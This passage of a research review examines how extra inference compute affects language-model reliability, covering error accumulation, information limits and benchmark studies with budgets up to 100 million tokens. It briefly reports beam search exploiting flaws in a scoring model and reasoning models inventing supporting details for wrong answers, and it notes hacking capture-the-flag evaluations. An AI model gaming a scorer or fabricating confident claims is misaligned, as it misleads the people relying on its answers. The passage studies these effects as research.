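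Better accuracy and better repair have the same effect in this formula, but repair makes a longer chain worthwhile because an error then adds some rework instead of ruining the whole task. Without repair, extra steps only add chances to fail. If each error in a 500-step task requires 20 steps of rework, a 1% error rate raises the total to about 625 steps, because the rework contains errors too. A larger budget can cover the additional 125 steps, but it cannot make up for an error that the model never notices.

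Repairs can introduce errors. If the model in the first example also makes one correct step in a thousand wrong by trying to fix it, its chance of success drops from 95% to 58%.

Errors are easier to catch in some tasks than in others. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, analysed a perfect checker that inspects the text so far and corrects any deviation. Such a checker is most realistic for tasks like programming, where a missing bracket or a wrong type usually breaks something nearby. In a poem, whether a word fits may depend on lines the model has not written yet, so checking the text so far cannot settle it. Whether a research decision is right may also depend on later steps, and this is true of many such decisions.

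Some evidence suggests that models repair errors when enough reasoning follows them. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that an error inserted late in a chain of reasoning harmed the final answer more than the same error inserted early. Training can also improve recovery. In *Reflective Recovery* (2026), models trained on examples of recovering from their own mistakes scored higher on most reasoning benchmarks as the training set grew from 2,000 to 10,000 examples. A comparison method without recovery examples improved less steadily, and its AIME 2025 score fell from 35.3% to 30.0% as the set grew from 8,000 to 10,000. But that exam has only 30 problems, so the drop was fewer than two problems and may be noise.

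### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that all steps are equally risky and that an error at one step does not affect the risk at the next. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the first assumption, arguing that the surrounding text makes most tokens nearly certain and that errors are concentrated in a few key ones. For example, a 10,000-token answer might contain 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and be practically safe elsewhere. It would then be right 82% of the time, whereas with a 1% error rate at every token it would almost never be right. The number of tokens in a chain is therefore a poor guide to how likely it is to fail.

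Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They marked each new turn only on whether the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, so an old error did not count twice. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long record that had no errors, but they still did worse when it contained some.

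Reasoning models did not have this problem. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern of the earlier text. They also noticed that the models did not refer to their earlier answers when reasoning about a new turn.

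For models that do repeat their errors, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula in which each error adds to the risk of error at later steps, so the error rate grows exponentially along the chain. If the rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% per step, it reaches 2% by step 300. These figures are only illustrative, since the paper did not fit the formula to data.

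Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independent-error formula fitted their results badly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, using 200,000 prompts in all. They attribute the mistakes to noise in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out the earlier tokens that matter. Small errors in attention add up along the text, and the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. In a simple case, their formula becomes

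accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. With r = 0.0001, it compares as follows with independent errors that give the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

When small errors accumulate, a model gets almost perfect results on short tasks, but its accuracy falls steeply on longer ones, which can look like a sudden loss of the ability to reason. Raju and Netrapalli assumed that these errors are correlated along the text, but a version of their formula with uncorrelated errors fitted the data about equally well, so it remains unclear how the errors accumulate. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods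 for problems of different lengths. The formula worked when the prompt prescribed a single method.

### Long sums and a million moves

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found a more gradual decline. They tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training smaller open models to imitate its reasoning model R1. The four tasks were simple, and included adding up a list of numbers and checking whether brackets match. Each problem had up to 500 items, and the researchers used 100 random problems of each size.

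On the addition task, the success rate fell roughly in proportion to exp(−n/ν), where n is the length of the list and ν was 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Independent errors would produce the same curve if the smallest model had a 3.7% chance of a fatal error on each number and the largest a 0.3% chance. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6.

This does not rule out accumulating noise, because both statistical models Laber and colleagues compared assumed an exponential decline. The researchers also did not vary the inference budget. The language models decided how much to write, up to 75,000 tokens, and their correct answers were longer on larger problems. The results come from one family of fairly old models and may not apply to others. Still, a simple program can solve each task by going through the list once, so the failures were not due to any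 theoretical limit on what written steps can compute.

A similar decline on puzzles caused a dispute. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but that both scored zero once the puzzles were large enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the tests confused reasoning ability with limits on output length, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

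Later experiments suggest that the models mainly struggled to carry out a long procedure without a mistake. Raju and Netrapalli told models exactly how to find each move in the Tower of Hanoi, and accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six without writing out steps. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. GPT-5's result works out to about one uncaught error in 10,000 steps.

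*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. In each call, it gave the model the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position, which it passed on to the next call. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to contain a mistake, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

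If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, the right move is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). At p = 99%, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of a million correct moves in a row, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

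Voting works here because the right move is nearly always the model's most likely answer. Sinha and colleagues gained very little when they took votes on the final answer to a long sum. Meyerson and colleagues could also supply the strategy and divide the task into single moves in advance, and a program of a few lines could have solved the puzzle. Their method can remove most execution errors from a task that somebody already knows how to divide into small steps with clear answers, but research rarely takes that form.

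### What reasoning cannot supply

Even a model that made no errors could only work out what follows from the information in its weights and its context (the text in front of it). If nobody recorded the temperature on a certain mountain at noon on a certain day in 1700, a model can estimate it from the season and the climate, but no amount of thinking will recover the exact figure.

Majumdar puts this in terms of information theory. Let X be the input and Y the right answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the input, and I(X; Y) is the amount of that uncertainty that the input removes. The most reliable model possible can remove only the share

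reliability ceiling = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. A chain of reasoning is computed from the input, the weights and random choices, so it cannot contain information about the answer that was missing from all of them. In Majumdar's version, X is only the prompt, but the argument also works if X includes everything the model learned in training.

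For example, a lab might want to know whether a training method that improves small models will still help at a thousand times the scale. Suppose three in ten methods with similar early results kept their advantage at that scale, and nothing known in advance distinguishes those three from the others. The best forecast is that the method will lose its advantage, which is right 70% of the time. Neither more reasoning nor a vote among a thousand copies of the model can improve on this, because neither adds evidence.

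Now suppose the lab tries the method at a tenth of full scale, and that the results of such trials match the full-scale results 90% of the time. A good result raises the chance that the method works at full scale from 30% to 79%, and a bad result lowers it to 5%. Forecasts based on the trial result are right 90% of the time.

In practice, existing evidence often supports conclusions that nobody has noticed, and reasoning can find them. For example, a model might realise that a method fixes a problem that only small networks have. But there are few general rules to reason from. Laber and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a single curve for how the results of fine-tuning (further training a finished model on example answers) improve with scale, and that these results depend strongly on the experimental set-up.

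*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar choice that DeepSeek's developers faced with R1. They could train smaller models on 800,000 samples from R1 or run the same large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, and they ran experiments to decide. Training on R1's samples produced the models that Laber and colleagues later tested. DeepSeek's developers also reported that two early approaches had failed. One was a search through possible continuations, as in game programs. There were exponentially more possibilities than in chess, and limiting the search could leave the model stuck on a mediocre solution.

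A training run is a computation, so a model with unlimited compute and every detail of the run, including the code and data, could work out the result by reasoning. It would have to go through all the run's arithmetic in text, which would take far more compute than doing the run. A model couldn't work out the result of a drug trial this way, because nobody can write a complete description of the patients' bodies into a prompt.

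### Getting the missing information

One answer to this argument is that a model can search for documents, run programs and request experiments. Majumdar's theory allows for this by dividing the shortfall from perfect reliability into a part that more information could close and a part that remains because the right answer depends on taste. A new source raises the ceiling only if it reveals something about the answer that the input did not, as a medical test or an unfamiliar document can. A calculator's output follows entirely from the numbers in the prompt, so by Majumdar's own theorem it cannot raise the ceiling, although Majumdar lists calculators among the tools that do. Calculators help by reducing mistakes.

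Once a model can use such sources, the limits become access, money and waiting time. A search engine cannot find a result that a company never published, and a hospital may refuse to share its records. Ten thousand copies of a model can propose ten thousand experiments in an afternoon, but a lab that can afford only ten has to choose among them. Good reasoning can make each experiment more informative, and more money can pay for others to run at the same time, but neither makes a given experiment finish sooner. If each experiment takes three weeks and depends on the previous result, a lab can finish only 17 in a year, even if the model thinks instantly.

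## Benchmark experiments with large token budgets

Theory explains why extra compute should help on some tasks and not others, but not how much it helps a particular model. Researchers measure that by running the model with different budgets on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers or automatic tests. In the most detailed study below, multiplying the budget many times added about 12 percentage points to scores on two benchmarks and almost nothing on a third.

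### Two earlier studies

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how the gain from test-time compute depends on question difficulty. They had PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, answer each of 500 MATH questions 2,048 times, and sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model was right. They then compared several ways of using up to 256 attempts per question.

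One method was beam search, which writes several possible first steps, keeps the ones that a scoring model rates highest, extends those, and repeats. On the third and fourth difficulty levels, beam search consistently beat choosing the best of many complete answers. On the two easiest levels, its results got worse as the budget grew. The search began to exploit flaws in the scoring model. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

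No method made much progress on the hardest level. This is partly because of how the questions were sorted, since the hardest level contains those that a single attempt was least likely to solve. If a model solves a question once in 2,000 attempts, 256 attempts have only a 12% chance of including a correct answer.

Snell and colleagues also trained a version of the model to revise its answers. Its accuracy kept improving over a long series of revisions, but it turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. The researchers therefore used a vote or a verifier to pick an answer from the series. The model did best on easy questions when it used the entire budget for revisions, and on hard ones when it used a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty gave the same accuracy as picking the best of many separate attempts, with up to four times less compute.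 That figure excludes the compute used to generate 2,048 answers per question to estimate difficulty.

The researchers then compared the small model, given extra inference compute, with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, keeping the total compute for training and inference equal. The small model often did better on easy and medium questions, but on the hardest ones, using the compute for training worked better.

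In 2025, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested nine models on a wider range of tasks in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. The tasks covered mathematics, science, scheduling, navigation, spatial reasoning and two classic computing problems that become very hard as they grow. One of these was the travelling-salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of points. GPT-4o solved 42% of the easy travelling-salesman problems with one attempt. This rose to 95% when the researchers increased the number of calls to the model, up to 256, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. On the hard problems, the same increase made no significant difference.

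How much the models reasoned also varied between tasks. On the scheduling problems, reasoning models produced longer outputs as the problems got harder, and their accuracy held up fairly well. On travelling-salesman problems, their outputs stopped getting longer after about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, and their accuracy fell much faster. Longer outputs did not always bring better results. On the 2025 AIME exam, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores were within three points of each other.

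One of the study's more optimistic results is weaker than it looks, because random guessing would do about as well. On GPQA's four-option multiple-choice science questions, at least one of five answers from GPT-4o was right 74% of the time, while five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. Balachandran and colleagues took GPT-4o's result as a sign that a good verifier could nearly close the gap with the best reasoning model, which scored 78% with single answers.

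### How the AI Security Institute set up its tests

Both studies used models that are now old, and budgets that are small by current standards. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute published results for newer models with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens. Their main experiment compared six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. It used five benchmarks:

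- FrontierMath: 12 very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert-level questions from many academic fields, without the multiple-choice ones, which a model could solve by guessing repeatedly.
- HealthBench: 100 difficult conversations about health, which another language model marks against criteria written by doctors.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software, with tests.
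- TerminalBench: 86 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, also with tests.

The study added earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total number of models to 12. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Each attempt had a budget of 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones.

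Every model worked in the same simple harness and made five separate attempts at each task under each set of conditions. Context compaction, which replaces older text with summaries, let attempts run for millions of tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. After each submission, the harness prompted it to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach.

In one condition, the model received no feedback beyond a message that its answer had been saved. In the other, the harness reported whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and the attempt ended once an answer was fully correct. In the hacking tests, the model always received confirmation when it had succeeded.

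Another rule ended attempts that had stalled. If a model submitted three or more answers in a row without using its tools in between, a small language model judged whether they all meant the same thing, and the attempt ended if they did. On FrontierMath, the rule also applied when the model had used its tools between submissions.

In both conditions, an attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later submitted a different answer. The curves of performance against tokens therefore cannot fall.

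### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared performance at their maximum budgets with performance at the budgets other testers typically use. For the two software benchmarks, other testers limit time or the number of turns, so the researchers estimated how many tokens their own models had used by the point where those limits would have stopped them. These limits vary widely, and the researchers used the top of the range as the baseline.

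The gains come from budget increases of very different sizes. The FrontierMath budget grew tenfold, while the TerminalBench budget grew by little more than a third. To adjust for this, the last column below shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the larger budget to the smaller. This column is calculated from the study's averages and does not appear in the study.

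| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain and spread (points) | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.67 ± 10.99 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.26 ± 0.99 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.87 ± 10.40 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.27 ± 0.31 | 1.0 |
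| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.32 ± 0.42 | 0.1 |

Humanity's Last Exam has the largest total gain, just ahead of FrontierMath, while TerminalBench gains almost as little as HealthBench. When gains are measured per tenfold increase in token budget, TerminalBench rises to second place and SWE-Bench Pro overtakes HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. That is true of the budgets they tested, but TerminalBench gained little mainly because they could extend its budget only slightly.

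The rate for TerminalBench is very uncertain because it is estimated from a small gain over a narrow range of budgets. Applying the same arithmetic to the spread gives a range of about 2 to 16 points per tenfold increase. A budget of 100 million tokens would not necessarily add nine points, since the curve could flatten before then.

The spreads for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains, so some models gained far more than others. On FrontierMath, each of the 12 problems is worth 8.3 points, and the average gain is between one and two extra problems. The usual budgets for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are larger than they look, because the published limits count only the tokens the model writes, while the study's budgets also count the tokens it reads.

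### What a plateau shows

McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve had flattened by its growth over the last doubling of the budget. They called the remaining growth weak if it was below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, or less than 0.3 points for that doubling.

By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still making progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, probably because it had reached a point it could not get past. Mythos Preview, the newest, had also levelled off, but it had already completed most of the steps, which is probably why.

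On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the later ones, most of which kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off within the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback, five of the six levelled off before 5 million. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

A few results can change the outcome of this test for a plateau. Each model made 430 attempts at TerminalBench tasks under each condition, so two late successes were enough for its curve to count as rising. On FrontierMath it made only 60 attempts. A single success in the second half of the budget would give a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget, so a curve could count as flat only if that half produced no new successes.

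Most attempts never came close to using up their budgets. When the model received no feedback, the rule against repeated answers ended nearly all attempts on HealthBench, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of attempts, about a third, ran out of tokens. Some of the attempts that ended in repetition had already found the right answer. But even among attempts that never solved their task, between 92% and 100% of those on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended this way.

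The HealthBench result therefore shows that these models, when left to decide for themselves, soon settled on an answer and had no use for the rest of the budget. It doesn't show that 10 million tokens of medical reasoning are no more useful than 16,000. The models' behavior is still a real limit on what a customer could buy, because the harness prompted them to try a different approach after every submission. A different harness might have got better answers from the same models, for example by giving them medical literature to search or assigning several copies to argue for different diagnoses.

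The marking on HealthBench is also noisy. When McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models mark a sample of the same answers, their scores correlated at only 0.78, and different judges' average scores differed by up to 0.15 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. This noise could hide small improvements in the answers. The researchers suggest that the flat curve might reflect missing medical knowledge, the marking, an unsuitable harness, or some combination.

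A plateau in benchmark scores depends on the model, the harness and the scoring method, so it is weak evidence about the subject the benchmark covers.

### The value of knowing that an answer is wrong

McFadyen and colleagues separately measured how much models gained from being allowed to resubmit. The table compares success on the first submission with success on any submission, averaged over the six models.

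| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. It mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, probably because the models had no tools there and no other way to find out that they were wrong. On the software tasks, models could run the program to see whether it worked, and on FrontierMath they had tools to calculate with.

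On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the total gain. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three were enough. On TerminalBench, models needed 14 submissions without feedback and five with it.

On HealthBench, resubmission added about 14 points on average, while a budget 625 times larger added 0.3. The difference probably arises because answers about health are short, so two or three fit within the first 16,000 tokens. The two figures also use different scales, because for the resubmission analysis the researchers counted an attempt as successful if its best answer scored above the median.

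The feedback in these tests came from an answer key, which is a nearly perfect verifier. Software tests and proof checkers can give similar feedback in real work. But for an open question in history or medicine, anyone who could reliably tell the model its answer was wrong would already know much about the right one. The 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam therefore shows what models can do when someone else can recognise the right answer.

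Even the gains without feedback overstate what a user would get, because the user would not know which submission to accept. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission of each attempt without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. A small pilot suggested that a language model could often identify the right submission on some benchmarks.

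### One long attempt or ten short ones

The researchers also used their data to compare serial and parallel scaling. For each benchmark, they estimated how well a model would do if it spent the maximum budget on one attempt or divided it equally among ten. They again counted a task as solved if any attempt contained a correct submission.

Dividing the budget among ten attempts raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. Success rose from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and by only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On these last three benchmarks, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget was near its maximum. A programming agent may need a million tokens just to understand the software and test a change, so a tenth of a small budget is not enough to finish the task.

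These results suggest that the plateaus on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench may not be final. A model that keeps repeating itself in one attempt may find a different answer when it starts over. But the figures measure coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts is correct, so they assume a perfect way of choosing among the attempts.

Noisy marking may also have produced part of the gain on HealthBench, because the measure credits the best score and each extra submission gives the judge another chance to mark too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because the judge was as likely to mark too high as too low, but that reasoning applies to an average score rather than the best one. Noisy marking can't explain much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers in a sample.

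Newer models generally gained less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

### What newer models do with a large budget

Newer models usually scored higher at the maximum budget, and McFadyen and colleagues examined three possible reasons. A newer model might solve more tasks, solve the same tasks more reliably, or solve them with fewer tokens. The researchers counted a task as solvable by a model if at least two separate attempts solved it, which excludes most lucky successes.

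The main reason was that newer models could solve more tasks. This held on all six benchmarks in the analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. In the study's statistical model, the newest system was about 63 percentage points more likely than the oldest to be able to solve a FrontierMath problem of average difficulty. The difference was 49 points for the capture-the-flag tasks, 25 for TerminalBench, 19 for Humanity's Last Exam, 10 for HealthBench and between 3 and 4 for SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, the improvement was greatest on the hardest tasks.

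Newer models were also more reliable on the tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench. Token use fell less consistently. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens per solved task as the oldest, but there was no significant reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

A large budget did not make up for using an older model. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 had the same 10 million tokens as their successors, but they levelled off without solving some problems that the later models could solve. This fits Snell and colleagues' results on their hardest questions, where more training helped but more inference did not. Because newer models do better with the same budget, the study's plateaus probably underestimate what current models can do, since the newest models in its main experiment date from early 2026.

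### How far the results can be trusted

The FrontierMath results are the least reliable. They rest on 12 public problems, and the newer models may have been trained on some of them. If so, memorization could explain part of the improvement between generations.

The study's measured gains are probably too low because it used one simple harness. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods so that others could reproduce them, and they describe the results as a lower bound on what better methods could achieve. Their harness did not search through alternatives with a verifier, for example, or divide work between cooperating agents. The generous scoring raises the measured gains, because a model gets credit for a correct answer even if it abandoned that answer. It is hard to know which effect is larger, and this probably differs between benchmarks.

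The weaker claim, that gains from inference compute are uneven across tasks, still holds. For each tenfold increase in inference compute, the same models in the same harness gained about 12 points on FrontierMath and a tenth of a point on HealthBench. That difference would be very large even if the figures were well off.

### When a model has to choose its own answer

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (October 2026) introduced SELF-POT, a benchmark of 350 tasks: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 tasks in a computer terminal. They scored only the final answer the system submitted. They tested five cheaper reasoning models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5). Each model could use one, two or four times the budget of a single attempt, and every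 call counted towards the limit, including calls to judge or criticise an answer. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, answered each task once for comparison.

With the fourfold budget on mathematics and programming, a model wrote three answers and then used the rest of the budget to read them and choose one. On programming, the models' success rate was on average 8.6 percentage points lower than when they answered once, mainly because the judging step often returned no usable choice and the system then submitted nothing.

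Yang and colleagues tried other ways of choosing among the programs the models had already written. The results below are out of 500 because five models each attempted 100 problems.

| Method | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Answer once | 419 |
| Write three, and let the model choose | 376 |
| Write three, let the model choose, and keep the first program if it returns no choice | 437 |
| Write three, and keep the one that passes the most public examples | 453 |

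The public examples are the sample inputs and outputs that come with each problem. Running them takes no model tokens, and choosing programs by the results gave a correct program in 453 of the 457 cases where the researchers found one. GLM-5 gained the most from this method. It wrote a correct program for 88 of its 100 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55 when it judged them itself, compared with 87 when the choice was based on the public examples. In the earlier formula, success is coverage times the chance of choosing correctly, and nearly all the loss came from the second factor.

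Much of the apparent failure of extra compute was a fault in the software around the model. Keeping the first program when the judge gave no answer turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6 without using more compute. Qwen3-Next's poor judging on mathematics is harder to fix. It wrote a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted a correct answer to only 30, choosing a wrong one for the other eight.

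Mathematics scores still improved by an average of 4.0 points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 46 correct answers to 52, while Opus 5.5 got 57 with one attempt. Flash had little room to improve on programming because it solved 99 of the 100 problems with a single attempt.

The largest gap remaining after extra compute was on the app workflows, in which a model might have to find information in one app and act on it in another. Opus 5.5 solved 148 of the 160 tasks (93%), while the best result from any of the cheaper models was 82 (51%). Flash got that result by drafting two plans and carrying out the better one, but it had already solved 78 without the extra plan. When Flash instead reviewed its work after every two steps, it solved only 55.

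SELF-POT did not let models restart a workflow or choose among several completed ones, because actions such as sending a message or deleting a file change an agent's surroundings. Models could use the extra budget only for more planning or more review. The results also provide little evidence about whether planning helps in general, because some models seldom reached the stage of carrying out a plan. In one set-up, MiniMax M2.5 failed before that stage in 159 of 160 workflows, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 117.

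### Why these budgets cannot settle the stronger claim

SELF-POT can show how a system wastes its first few attempts, but it cannot test the stronger claim that no affordable budget would let today's models replace human researchers. A fourfold increase is only about 0.6 orders of magnitude, and in mathematics and programming it allowed only three answers, far too few for problems that a model solves once in a hundred attempts. The most expensive set-up for the cheaper models cost an average of about 62 cents per task, a tiny fraction of what a company would pay for a research result. Yang and colleagues note that the few budgets they tested do not give a full curve of accuracy against spending.

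The AI Security Institute used far larger budgets, but its results still do not settle the matter. Its researchers tested up to 100 million tokens on one task and no more than 30 million on any task outside hacking, and several performance curves were still rising at the largest budgets tested. Larger budgets on the same benchmarks would show where those curves level off, but not whether a model can do research, because in both studies people had chosen every problem and supplied a way to mark the answer.

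## Experiments in which longer reasoning does not help

In the AI Security Institute's tests, models mostly chose when to stop, so a flat curve like HealthBench's may only mean that they stopped early. Other researchers have made models reason for longer, or compared a model's long answers with its short ones. They found that extra reasoning adds little to factual recall and lowers accuracy on some simple tasks, and that the size of any benefit depends on the model's training. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models can use far larger budgets.

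### Recalling facts

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on questions they had to answer from memory. SimpleQA questions are about single obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. FACTS Parametric questions are the kind people type into a search engine. FRAMES questions require combining facts. For example, to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died, a model has to recall that he died in 1973 and that *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out that year.

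To lengthen the reasoning, the researchers raised the effort setting on some models and the budget of thinking tokens on others. With the open models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", then counted correct answers, false answers and abstentions.

More reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but no more at high effort, although it wrote over twice as much. False answers often became more common, rising on SimpleQA by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

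Accuracy can stay level while false answers increase because the model attempts more questions:

share of false answers = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that are wrong

Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 questions after brief reasoning and gets 30 right. After longer reasoning, it answers 65 and gets 32 right. Its accuracy rises by two points, but its false answers rise from 10 to 33. This is close to what happened with gpt-oss-20b. At high effort, 95% of its new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort.

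The same explanation applies to the models that improved. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers when it reasoned for longer, but in 93% of the SimpleQA cases where it stopped giving a false answer, it said instead that it did not know. The instructions also had a large effect on willingness to answer. Qwen3-8B gave false answers to 30% of SimpleQA questions when told to decline if unsure, and to more than 90% without that instruction.

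Zhao and colleagues also saw signs of confirmation bias. In one example, gpt-oss-20b was trying to recall when an AI association had honoured a certain researcher. At low effort it gave up. At high effort it suggested 2005, made up supporting details, became "fairly sure", and gave that wrong date as its answer. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the model's reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. Because the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort. The model then spent most of its extra reasoning returning to that answer.

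A little reasoning did help. GPT-5 answered 20% of SimpleQA questions correctly with almost no reasoning and 41% after reasoning for an average of 477 tokens. On FRAMES its accuracy rose from 15% to 65%, partly because it had declined three quarters of the questions when it could not reason. Many of these facts were evidently in the model's weights, and a few hundred tokens were enough to retrieve and combine them.

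Parallel attempts helped little more than longer reasoning did. Voting among 15 answers left o3-mini's accuracy unchanged and reduced its false answers by about five points, mostly because "I don't know" won the vote instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most on SimpleQA, about four points.

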